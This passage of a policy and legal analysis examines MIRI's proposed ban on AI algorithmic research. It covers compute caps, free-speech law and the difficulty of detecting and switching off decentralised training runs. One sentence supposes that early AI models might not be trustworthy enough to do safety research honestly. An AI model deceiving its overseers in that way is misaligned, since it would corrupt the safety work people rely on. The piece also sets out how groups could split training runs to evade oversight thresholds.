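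A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 methods, as would a cap on total FLOP at the amount used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Nine of the methods needed negligible computation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which their inventors could test without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed many chips. ZeRO, which divides a model's parameters, gradients and running averages among many processors so that each needs less memory, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

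The most striking case is the transformer. All the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight processors, by Barnett's estimate. An RTX 5090 is more than twice as fast as that machine, and at half its 16-bit speed it could repeat the calculations in about four and a half days. Neither a limit of 16 H100s nor a limit of one would have prevented the discovery. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

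Barnett's figures leave out some of the compute used in research. He counted only the experiments that researchers reported, so he missed failed attempts and later tests of whether ideas held up in larger models. He also could not include secret innovations at companies such as OpenAI, and he did not study post-training. But people with less hardware might have managed with fewer experiments.

### Do discoveries need large experiments?

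If finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, as Sastry and colleagues suspected, limits on hardware would already achieve part of what a research ban is meant to achieve. Scher cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two leading Google researchers, as saying that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones. A company therefore has to test ideas at scale to find the good ones. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the most important innovations helped large models most also supports this view. But nobody outside the companies knows how much a lack of compute slows their research, and Scher reports that studies of the question disagree.

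Barnett's own data suggest that research is coming to need more computation. Among innovations that needed more than negligible computation, the FLOP used to develop one grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.1. If both trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. The draft's limits on hardware and training would then obstruct most such work, even without Article VIII.

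However, researchers may have used more compute because they had more, not because their ideas required it. Barnett found that experiments on faster hardware tended to use more FLOP, which fits this explanation. He also shares the concern that strict caps would turn researchers towards ideas that suit small machines.

The need for large experiments therefore protects better against a secret frontier project than against a group training a model on home hardware. The frontier project would have to confirm that its ideas worked at scale, which it could hardly do without monitored chips. The home group would only need ideas that worked on its own machines, and could test them there. The best reassurance about such a group is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that improvements at small scale have been modest so far.

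Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress and that governments would probably need laws as well. He co-wrote MIRI's draft, so this conclusion supports his own proposal. But the same data make his proposal look harder to enforce, because about half of the discoveries needed so little hardware that inspectors would have had trouble finding the people who made them.

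### When AI systems do the research

Every measure aimed at researchers assumes that the researchers are human. In 2025, when the draft was written, its authors thought existing models probably couldn't speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. In June 2026, Scher wrote that the leading companies were working to automate their engineers' and researchers' jobs, although people were still important. He expected the balance to shift toward AI within several years, and thought AI systems might be doing much or even all of the research by the time an agreement took effect.

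AI systems that can do the work of researchers would undermine counts of human researchers. People take years to train, have homes and employers, and may report a crime out of conscience, whereas anyone with enough chips could copy an AI researcher as often as they like. A secret project that now needs both experts and compute would then need only compute and a copy of the right model.

Using AI to look for better training methods would not need much compute either. Barnett notes that a company may need 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and the draft allows unregistered clusters with up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so such a cluster could hold one of these models. If the model was good enough at AI research, the cluster's owner could use it to do this work without employing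 anyone. A single gaming card could not hold a model of that size, but Scher expects that smaller models that can run on consumer hardware would be especially hard to detect.

Deleting a dangerous model would not be enough, because developers save many copies during training and spread them across many chips. Nobody has found a way to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore argues that governments must act before anyone trains a model that can do AI research by itself.

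Scher suggests several ways to do this. An agreement could limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But a low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because a user may later find a way to bring it out. Monitored chips could be restricted to approved models, or software could check what people asked their models to do. Neither measure would affect unmonitored chips. The closest precedent for approved models, copy protection on films and music, has a poor record.

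If AI systems did the research, monitoring them closely would raise fewer objections than tracking thousands of scientists, because AI systems have no legal rights to privacy or free movement. But inspectors would need to know where the systems were running, so they would again have to find small amounts of hardware, which the research ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What would a ban cost?

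Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up benefits from better AI, end the US lead in the field, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They expect that existing models could stay in use, and the draft's exceptions would still allow some large training runs.

In his talk, Scher compares the AI industry with the market for CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer. CFC sales were worth about $10 billion a year when countries agreed by treaty to phase out the chemicals. NVIDIA's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. Share values and yearly sales aren't directly comparable, but Scher's rough guess is that the AI industry is about 30 times larger. With far more money at stake, companies would have a stronger reason to oppose or weaken a ban.

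The restrictions would also do some harm outside AI. Scher and colleagues hope that this harm would be negligible, but Article VIII restricts advances in making AI-relevant chips, and they note elsewhere that factories use some of the same processes to make smartphone chips. A strict ban on improving chip manufacturing could therefore slow the improvement of phones and ordinary computers. The division could try to exempt manufacturing research for other products, but methods for making better phone chips could often be used to make better AI chips too.

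The exemption for specific applications has a similar weakness. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation. An official could reasonably have approved their paper that year as work on a specific application, and so let through a major general advance. Avoiding such mistakes would mean refusing a great deal of harmless research. Scher proposes that researchers in sensitive fields register their plans in advance, and suggests automating the review to keep it quick. He accepts that the later effects of research are hard to predict.

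He also warns that officials could use the powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents, and that even well-meaning officials could apply the rules badly. The danger would be greatest with measures that let inspectors read researchers' files or track their movements. Whistleblower protections would give a government little new power.

Some people who also want to slow AI down object that a ban would harm safety research. They argue that safety researchers need more capable models as well as time, because they learn from experiments on those models and could use them as assistants, so a long halt would leave them studying old systems. Many useful methods also improve both safety and capabilities. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, helps make a model follow its users' wishes, and Barnett also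 counts it among the advances in post-training.

The draft partly answers this objection by exempting safety evaluations from the training limits. Its supporters add that a team that lacks compute could ask the international body for more. Scher and colleagues reject the idea that researchers should wait for more capable models to solve the problem. Early models might be unable to do the work or might not be trustworthy enough to do it honestly, and building more capable ones would make untrustworthiness more dangerous. Scher and colleagues would accept slower safety research in exchange for more time, possibly decades. That trade makes sense if the ban lasts that long, but if it failed after a few years, developers would resume with better hardware and less experience of how capable models behave.

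## Would restricting algorithms violate freedom of speech and research?

In the United States, a ban on publishing training methods would probably be unconstitutional, but a ban on using them for large unapproved training runs would probably be upheld. Bans on teaching a method or researching it in private are harder to judge. MIRI's draft agreement would forbid all four activities once its technical body had classified a method as prohibited. Putting the ban in a treaty would not avoid the constitutional limits, because an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights (*Reid v. Covert*, 1957, lead opinion).

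### Four acts a law might forbid

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech or of the press. The table applies the amendment to DiLoCo, a training method in which distant machines rarely exchange updates.

| Act | Example | Likely protection in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Posting a paper or source code about DiLoCo | Strong for the paper, less certain for the code |
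| Teaching | Giving a university course, or coaching a group that plans an illegal run | Strong for the course, weak for the coaching |
| Running | Using DiLoCo to train a model on 500 home GPUs | Weak |
| Researching privately | Testing a new version at home and telling nobody | Strong for thinking and writing, uncertain for experiments |

Publishing has the most protection, especially against a prior restraint, which is an order that stops publication in advance. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government tried to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled against it 6–3. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show that disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

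Whether the law can punish teaching often depends on who the student is and what the teacher knows. A 1999 federal law makes it a crime to teach bomb-making if the teacher intends the lesson to help with a violent crime, or knows that a particular student plans one. A similar law on AI could cover a consultant to an illegal training run without affecting lecturers. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court went further and upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. The Court deferred to the government's judgement on national security, but stressed that people could still speak freely if they acted independently of the groups.

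Running a program is mostly conduct rather than speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine publisher had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. A federal appeals court treated the code as speech between programmers, but said that commands to a computer are never protected speech. A developer might compare a ban on training a language model, which produces text, to a ban on printing presses. The Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper in 1983, but that tax singled out the press. A training limit would apply to everyone and could be justified by the model's danger.

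The Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to conduct experiments. It has protected what people read at home, and a researcher's notes and equations would have similar protection. A government can ban growing a dangerous virus without restricting what people think about viruses. The line between ideas and experiments is harder to draw in AI, because a researcher may write a few lines of code and test them on the same computer a minute later.

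### Information that is secret from birth

The strongest US precedent for controlling ideas is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, unless the government decides to release it. This rule, often called "born secret", applies even to private citizens who have never seen a classified document.

In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland used public sources to write an article for *The Progressive* magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Department of Energy sued, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would do less harm than wrongly letting the article help another country build the bomb. In September a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article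 that November.

The case therefore ended without an appeal ruling. Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear rule as a precedent for their research restrictions, but acknowledge that its constitutionality is unresolved. Warren's order shows that a judge may stop publication if the feared harm is great enough. It also shows that such an order achieves little when other people can work out the same facts, since it delayed the article by only about seven months.

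Physical controls also support nuclear secrecy. A reader of Morland's article still needed uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely, whereas a reader of a paper on decentralised training may already own a suitable graphics card. A government therefore has a stronger reason to suppress the paper, but less protection if somebody else publishes the same idea.

### What happened to the encryption controls

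In the early 1990s, the US government classed encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued because he had to register as an arms dealer and obtain an export licence before he could publish an encryption program online. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code, the form of a program that people can read. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and never reheard it because the government had changed its rules.

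Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs to show how computers work. The government said he could export a printed book chapter containing such code without a licence, but not an electronic copy. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and compared it to a musical score that only trained readers understand. It left the lower court to decide whether the encryption controls passed intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to serve an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas and to restrict no more speech than necessary.

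Neither case produced a binding appeals court ruling against the controls, though people often cite both as proof that "code is speech". The government began relaxing the rules in 1996, when it moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list. In January 2000, it began letting people post source code online if they notified officials. Software companies had pressed for looser rules because they were losing foreign customers.

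The controls made it harder for US companies to sell strong encryption abroad, but they did not stop the methods from spreading. Supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, exported its source code as printed books and scanned the pages in Europe. The DVD program in *Corley* also spread despite the court's ruling. In 2004, a California court found too little evidence that the DVD encryption system was still a trade secret.

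MIRI's draft agreement would face a stronger objection than the encryption controls did. Those controls mainly limited exports, so Americans could still publish encryption methods in print and teach them within the United States. The agreement would stop Americans from publishing or teaching restricted training algorithms even there.

### When does code count as speech?

A February 2026 ruling makes it easier for a government to restrict working software. New Jersey prohibits giving its unlicensed residents files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, challenged the law. A unanimous Third Circuit panel held that the First Amendment can cover code but not purely functional code (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause, 2026).

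Whether a program is protected speech depends on the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and the ideas it expresses. Krause rejected the comparison of code to a musical score, because a score cannot carry out a task by itself. She also adopted a scholar's example of a bank robbery, which may be an excellent way to teach robbery but is not protected speech. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its files did or what they expressed, and had declined a chance to add this to its complaint.

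According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision improves technology companies' chances of protection, but only for code that judges consider expressive. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to review it, arguing that it conflicts with other appeals courts' rulings. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the docket showed no decision as of 2 December (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026).

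Under the Third Circuit's test, the form in which DiLoCo is published would matter. A paper in English and mathematics is ordinary speech, so the test for code would not apply. Source code with explanatory comments, posted so that other researchers could check the results, would probably be covered. A finished program that volunteers install without reading, which is what a large home network needs most, would have the weakest claim because it communicates almost nothing to them.

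The ruling also suggests how specific a ban would have to be. Defense Distributed argued that New Jersey's law was too vague, since one programmer might be able to use a file that another could not. Krause disagreed because a court could establish as a fact whether a file could program a printer to make a gun. The draft agreement's test is much less definite, because deciding whether a method would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence is partly a forecast, and experts disagree about it.

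A list of banned methods would be clearer, but researchers could get around it by slightly changing their methods. The draft's technical body could instead answer questions about borderline work in advance. That would help people comply, but if they needed an official's approval before publishing, the system would start to resemble the licensing that Bernstein challenged.

### Controls on patents and research money

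The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret. Scher and colleagues note that such an order can ban the inventor from publishing or even using the invention, and that officials have issued hundreds for cryptography. In the early 2020s about 6,000 orders of all kinds were in force. The law lets inventors seek compensation, and AI researchers who lost the use of a method could be allowed to do the same.

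However, the patent office can only review inventions that people submit to it. Developers of decentralised training have often published papers and code immediately, so a method could be widely available online before an official read a patent application. Publicity can also lead the government to withdraw a secrecy order. In 1978 it imposed one on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it within months after he and his university protested.

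Governments have more freedom to restrict research that they fund. In October 2014 the United States paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected about 20 projects, and officials later exempted around half of them. It ended in December 2017, when the health department began to review risky proposals individually.

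The United States tightened the rules again in May 2025. An executive order directed agencies to stop funding dangerous experiments of this kind in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend funding for them elsewhere until the White House had written a new policy, due within 120 days. It also called for a strategy on research done without federal money, which funding rules don't cover.

A funding pause for AI would have the same gap. It would affect universities, but the start-ups that have trained the largest decentralised models get their money mainly from investors. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could begin by restricting funding and publication. The funding restrictions would be fairly easy to defend in court, because the Constitution does not require the government to pay for every kind of research.

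### The closest AI precedent

In January 2025, the US government issued its first export control on model weights, a model's trained parameters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, to any country. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private.

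*BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that the control did not apply to models whose weights anyone could download. This exemption meant the government did not have to try to recall public information, but it also let a developer escape the control by releasing its model's weights to everyone. The rule therefore protected companies' secrets from foreign rivals but could not have kept a capability away from people in the United States.

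The Bureau of Industry and Security chose to control weights partly because model designs and supporting code are often already public or easy to reconstruct, while training new weights is usually much harder. This reasoning counts against an algorithm ban, since it implies that the bureau saw methods as a poor target for export controls. But it depends on training being expensive. If people could train a dangerous model on a few home computers, keeping existing weights secret would achieve much less.

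Companies never had to comply with the rule because the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before the main requirements would have started (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The bureau told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The new administration objected to the burden on companies and the damage to relations with other countries, so the withdrawal did not resolve any question about free speech.

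Some older controls come closer to restricting methods, though only for particular uses. In January 2020 the United States began requiring licences to export certain software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. In August 2020 China added some technology for personalised recommendations to its restricted exports, which gave it influence over any sale of TikTok's algorithm. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a broader bill that would ban US companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese partners. All three are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and none would stop an American from publishing a training method.

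By contrast, the European Union's AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and the EU's export controls on technology exclude basic research and information in the public domain.

### Would a ban on publishing DiLoCo survive?

Suppose Congress made it a crime to publish any method for training one model on machines that exchange updates less than once every 100 steps. The definition is clear enough, so the main dispute would be over the level of scrutiny. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech based on its subject, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work.

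The government would first argue for intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley*, because it would be objecting to what the method does rather than to anyone's opinion. If that failed, it would argue that preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest, and cite *Humanitarian Law Project* as evidence that a ban on sharing expertise can pass a demanding test. It could add that a method can't be withdrawn once it is published. Its best argument may be that without the ban it might have to monitor 100 million graphics cards, which would be worse for liberty.

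A researcher would answer that the paper can do harm only by informing its readers, so the law punishes communication itself. *Corley* supports the government's case for restricting working code, but offers much less support for restricting a written explanation. The danger is also remote, because even Covenant-72B only roughly matched a model from 2023 and needed data-centre chips.

The researcher could also point out that DiLoCo has been public since 2023 and that large companies have lawful reasons to train across several of their own data centres. Congress could also adopt a less restrictive rule that bans the dangerous training run but not the paper. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court said that the normal way to deter unlawful conduct is to punish the person who engages in it.

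On present evidence, the researcher has the better case. The government would have a stronger one if it could show that a specific unpublished method would soon let small groups train a model capable of killing many people, and that it had no practical way to find those groups. It might present its evidence in secret, as it did to Judge Warren. But it would need much more evidence than one such discovery to justify a permanent ban on a whole field.

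A narrower law would have a better chance. Congress could forbid people to supply ready-to-run training software to a group they know is planning an illegal run. Like the explosives law, this would target help with a particular act, and it would leave papers and ordinary teaching alone. But it would do less to slow algorithmic progress, and slowing that progress is the purpose of MIRI's ban.

### Scientific freedom outside the United States

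European law protects research more directly. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research shall be free of constraint, and Germany's constitution protects research and teaching as well as publication. A European researcher could therefore challenge a ban on private experiments without having to show that the experiments were a form of speech.

The EU Charter allows restrictions on these rights if they have a basis in law, preserve the essence of the right and are proportionate to a legitimate aim. Some research on human embryos has been a crime in Germany since 1991, and the Charter itself prohibits reproductive cloning. European governments can therefore ban whole lines of experiment, but these laws do not stop scientists from discussing the methods.

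A Dutch dispute came closer to censorship. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier made a strain of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government told him that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest, received the licence and published in 2012. A court agreed in 2013 that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. The episode left Europe without a clear ruling on whether a government may require permission to publish dangerous science, as *The Progressive* had left the United States.

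International law protects freedom of research in broad terms, but enforcement is weak. Countries that have joined the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights undertake to respect the freedom that scientific research needs, though they may limit it by law for the general welfare. China has ratified the covenant, while the United States signed it in 1977 but has not ratified it. China's constitution also includes a right to freedom of research, but its courts do not strike down laws that violate the constitution. Researchers would therefore have very different chances of challenging MIRI's agreement in the two countries that would lead it.

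### A heavy burden on few people or a light one on many

A ban on methods would affect researchers far more than a registry would affect most GPU owners. Some researchers would lose their profession, and others in related fields might face the draft's interviews and employment checks, so a researcher in California could have to answer questions from Chinese officials. Scher and colleagues expect that penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that countries explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

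These measures raise their own legal problems. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them. The US government could compel answers by granting immunity, but that would make it harder to prosecute the same person. In *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down an Arkansas law that made teachers list every organisation they had belonged to in the previous five years. A register limited to a researcher's employer and job would be easier to defend than one that included friends, political groups or movements.

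As a rough comparison, if 70,000 people, about the number who attend the leading AI conferences, each gave four two-hour interviews a year, the total would be 560,000 hours. Divided among 100 million GPU owners, that is about 20 seconds each per year. Almost any registration or licensing scheme for graphics cards would take owners longer than that.

Lost jobs would add much more to the burden of a research ban. If 5,000 people each lost a year's work of 2,000 hours, the total would be 10 million hours, or six minutes per GPU owner. Sorting out a single failed licence renewal could easily take an owner longer. The research ban also does better on wrongful suspicion, since the single check in the earlier false-alarm example flagged about 5 million innocent owners, around 70 times the number of conference attendees.

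But hours measure only part of the harm, because losing a career can damage someone's life in a way that six minutes of form-filling does not. A government could also mistreat a small group more easily, because most voters would not notice. On the other hand, a small group is easier to compensate and protect. Officials could give each researcher a lawyer and a right of appeal, which would be too expensive to do for everyone who owned a graphics card.

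A government could also pay researchers to accept restrictions voluntarily. Scher and colleagues mention that the United States gained influence over German rocket engineers after the Second World War by paying them well. A government could offer AI researchers other work on condition that they accepted interviews and let officials review their papers. US law already allows something similar. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for review. But researchers who refused would keep their ordinary rights, and they might be the ones the government most wanted to watch.

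Restricting research also has an advantage only if officials interview a short list of researchers, and that list could easily miss the people working on decentralised training. If officials extended the interviews to 10 million people with basic AI skills, the interviews would take 80 million hours a year, or 48 minutes per GPU owner. Many of the people interviewed would own the graphics cards that the research ban was meant to leave unmonitored.

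## Why is enforcement against decentralised training unclear?

To enforce a limit on training, an authority has to detect a run, trace it to particular machines and people, decide who is legally responsible, and stop it. A data centre makes this easier because it is a visible building whose owner keeps records and has a business to lose. A run on home GPUs would have no central building, and a fully decentralised run would have no organiser either. Nobody has completed a large run without an organiser, so no agency has yet had to apply the law to such a run.

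### Detecting a run

Ansari says cloud companies' billing records are the most readily available form of monitoring. They already show which chips a customer rents, for how long, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. A government could also require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. But these methods cover only rented hardware, and a customer can divide a job among several companies.

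Kryś and colleagues call splitting a training run to avoid a threshold "compute structuring". Investigators might detect it from the volume of data that groups of chips exchange and the internet addresses they contact, but cloud companies would have to share that information with one another. Kryś and colleagues found that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the risk. When the chips are in people's homes, no cloud company has this information to share.

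Public projects are easy to detect because they advertise for contributors. Covenant AI and Pluralis also published detailed accounts of their runs. A secret project would have to recruit privately, which limits its size. The machines in the Pluralis-8B run achieved roughly a quarter of their peak speed. At that fraction of its peak, an RTX 5090 performs about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, so a group would need about 600 of them, running day and night, to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year.

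Six hundred GPU owners would struggle to keep a training project secret for a year. But if the compute needed for a given model fell to a third each year, the same project would need about 67 GPUs after two years and seven after four. A small group of friends could supply seven GPUs, and detection would then depend on them giving themselves away.

### Tracing it to machines and people

Investigators who find a home computer training a neural network still have to prove which run it belongs to, because training thresholds apply to the total compute used to train a model, and each contributor's share may be far below them. At least 70 participants supplied the 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP used in the Covenant-72B run, an average of less than 7 × 10^21 each. That average is below the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins under MIRI's draft agreement, though the whole run used 48 times that threshold.

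The Covenant-72B run left good evidence for adding up the participants' shares. Lidin and colleagues explain that each participant uploaded its updates to its own storage account with the internet company Cloudflare, and that everyone on the network could see the account's location. A program called a validator tested samples of the updates to see how much they improved the model, and chose which ones to use. If an update improved the model more on random data than on the participant's assigned data, the validator gave that participant a negative score, because this suggested copying. An investigator could have joined the network, listed the accounts and sought a court order for their owners' names.

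A project that pays strangers needs records like these, or people will claim rewards for work they have not done. Volunteers who trust one another could manage with far fewer. Prosecutors might also have to show what each contributor knew, and someone who installs a program to support an open-source project may not know how many others have joined or how large the training run will become.

### Who is the provider of Covenant-72B?

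The question of who is responsible arises in practice under EU law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B used less compute than that. Covenant-72B generates text and used almost five times the threshold, so it is probably a general-purpose model. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

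Most of the Act's duties for such models fall on the provider. This is the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. It still counts as the provider if it is based outside the EU or gives the model away. If a group has a model developed for it by different people or organisations, the provider is usually the group's coordinator, but it might be the group itself. The Commission would decide case by case.

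The coordinator is the best candidate for the provider of Covenant-72B. Covenant AI developed the software that coordinated the run, according to Import AI, and Lidin and colleagues released the finished model under an open-source licence. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market if people in the EU can download it. A contributor that only lent eight B200 GPUs published nothing under its own name, so it is probably not a provider.

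The answer becomes less certain as a project moves away from this pattern. The table applies the guidelines to Covenant-72B and three imaginary projects, each of which trains a model with more than 10^23 FLOP.

| Project | Likely provider | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | Whether the Commission would treat the whole network as the provider |
| A network with anonymous organisers that publishes its model | The organisers or the network itself | Whether anyone could find them or collect a fine |
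| Hobbyists who give their model away and run no business | Possibly nobody | Whether they supplied it "in the course of a commercial activity", as the Act requires |
| A group that keeps its model to itself | Probably nobody | Whether it uses the model to provide a service or in ways that affect people's rights, which can count as placing it on the market |

The last case matters most for the dangers that worry MIRI. The AI Act regulates products, so a group that trained a dangerous model in secret and never supplied it to anyone might have no duties as a provider. Other laws would apply if the group used the model to commit a crime, but by then the training would be over.

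Even Covenant AI would have few duties. Providers of open-source models need not write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Charging for access to the model would end the exemption, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The Covenant-72B run rewarded contributors, which is not among the overview's examples of charging, so it is arguable whether this counts. The exemption would also end if the model posed systemic risk, but Covenant-72B was trained with far less than the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes such risk.

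A community could also continue training a published model after its coordinator leaves. Under the guidelines, people who modify a model normally become providers only if they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Covenant-72B, that threshold is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If separate groups each improved the model using less compute than this, it could change a great deal without anyone becoming the provider of the new version.

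### When the coordinator is in dispute

Participants may disagree about who is in charge. Covenant AI trained its model on Bittensor, a network that uses a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) to coordinate AI projects and reward contributors. Covenant AI left in April 2026 and alleged that Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, still had authority over the network and had suspended the company's payments (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*, 2026). Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend them (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026).

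This disagreement would matter to a regulator because an order against Steeves might halt a training run if he could cut off payments, but would achieve little otherwise.

Courts have some experience with groups that claim to have no leader. In 2022 a US regulator sued Ooki DAO, an online trading group whose members made decisions by voting with digital tokens. A federal judge ruled that the group could be sued as an unincorporated association and let the regulator deliver the court papers through the group's website help chat and discussion forum. The group never responded to the lawsuit, and in 2023 the court ordered it to pay about $644,000. A court can hold such a group responsible, but to enforce its order it must still find either someone who will obey it or property it can seize.

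### Can anyone switch it off?

Pluralis could have stopped the Pluralis-8B run at any time, because only its own machines held the first and last parts of the model. Covenant AI's control was less direct. If the validator had stopped choosing updates, the participants would have had nothing to combine. Cloudflare could also have closed the storage accounts, though the participants might have moved to another company.

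Removing a few contributors would have done much less, because the Covenant-72B network kept slightly more participants active than it needed so that it could quickly replace any that dropped out. If police had seized one participant's servers, they would have caused a brief disturbance at most.

Some developers are aiming for peer-to-peer networks, in which the participants' computers would coordinate training among themselves, with no central server or company. Kryś and colleagues warn that governments might have no obvious way to intervene in such a network, even if the model proved dangerous. Developers of decentralised AI also recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

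The problem would continue after training. Kryś and colleagues think governments keep some control even over published models, because running a powerful model for many users takes specialised chips that are mostly in large data centres. If developers also learn to run such models well over peer-to-peer networks, governments would lose that control. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU's AI Office could begin to order model recalls on 2 August 2026. An order could make a company take its model offline, but it could not delete the copies on people's home computers.

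US sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace, met a similar obstacle. The service uses programs on the Ethereum blockchain that nobody, including their developers, can change or remove. These programs kept running after the US Treasury imposed the sanctions in 2022. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because unchangeable programs that nobody could own were not property under the sanctions law.

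A training run is more fragile than a payment program because it needs many fast graphics cards for weeks, and their owners must keep paying for electricity. If a government made participation illegal and prosecuted a few people, many others would probably leave. In the Covenant-72B run, Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen the training schedule because participation was lower than planned. Fear of punishment might therefore stop a large public network even if it had no off-switch. It would be less effective against a small, committed group or contributors in a country that refused to prosecute them.

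### What the experts disagree about

Some analysts think decentralised training poses little problem for governments. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* (2025) reports Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's view that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases and have cloud providers share information about large customers. Linking small data centres would also take huge amounts of optical fibre, and laying that much is hard to hide.

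The article mostly concerns large companies that divide a run among their own data centres, which is distributed rather than decentralised training. It quotes Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, who considered it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of home computers because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Nothing since has disproved that, as Pluralis-8B was far from the frontier. The article also warns that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between chips, so a shift towards it could make monitoring harder. Erdil stressed how little anyone understood about this.

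Kryś and colleagues are more worried, but they still see a role for compute governance. Low-communication training lets a developer spread its chips across different locations but does not reduce the number it needs, and large companies can adopt any useful method that decentralised projects invent. They expect those companies to stay ahead and export controls to remain useful. They suggest the controls might also cover the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of a chip's memory, which affect how well the chips can train large models.

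Kryś and colleagues also see benefits that a ban would lose. Hospitals, companies or individuals might train a shared model on private data without moving it off their own computers, and countries could cooperate without sending data abroad. Widely owned models could also keep a few companies from gaining too much power. They therefore take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall, and recommend judging its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools.

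Other critics reject the approach itself. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter essay, argues that publishing a threshold shows people exactly how small to make each part of a run. It describes training on millions of personal devices as possible but unlikely. It also compares attempts to control AI with the war on drugs, arguing that they would push development out of sight and leave governments with less control than before. The essay leaves open whether a run could combine different owners' machines or different kinds of chip. The Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B runs have since shown that both are possible.

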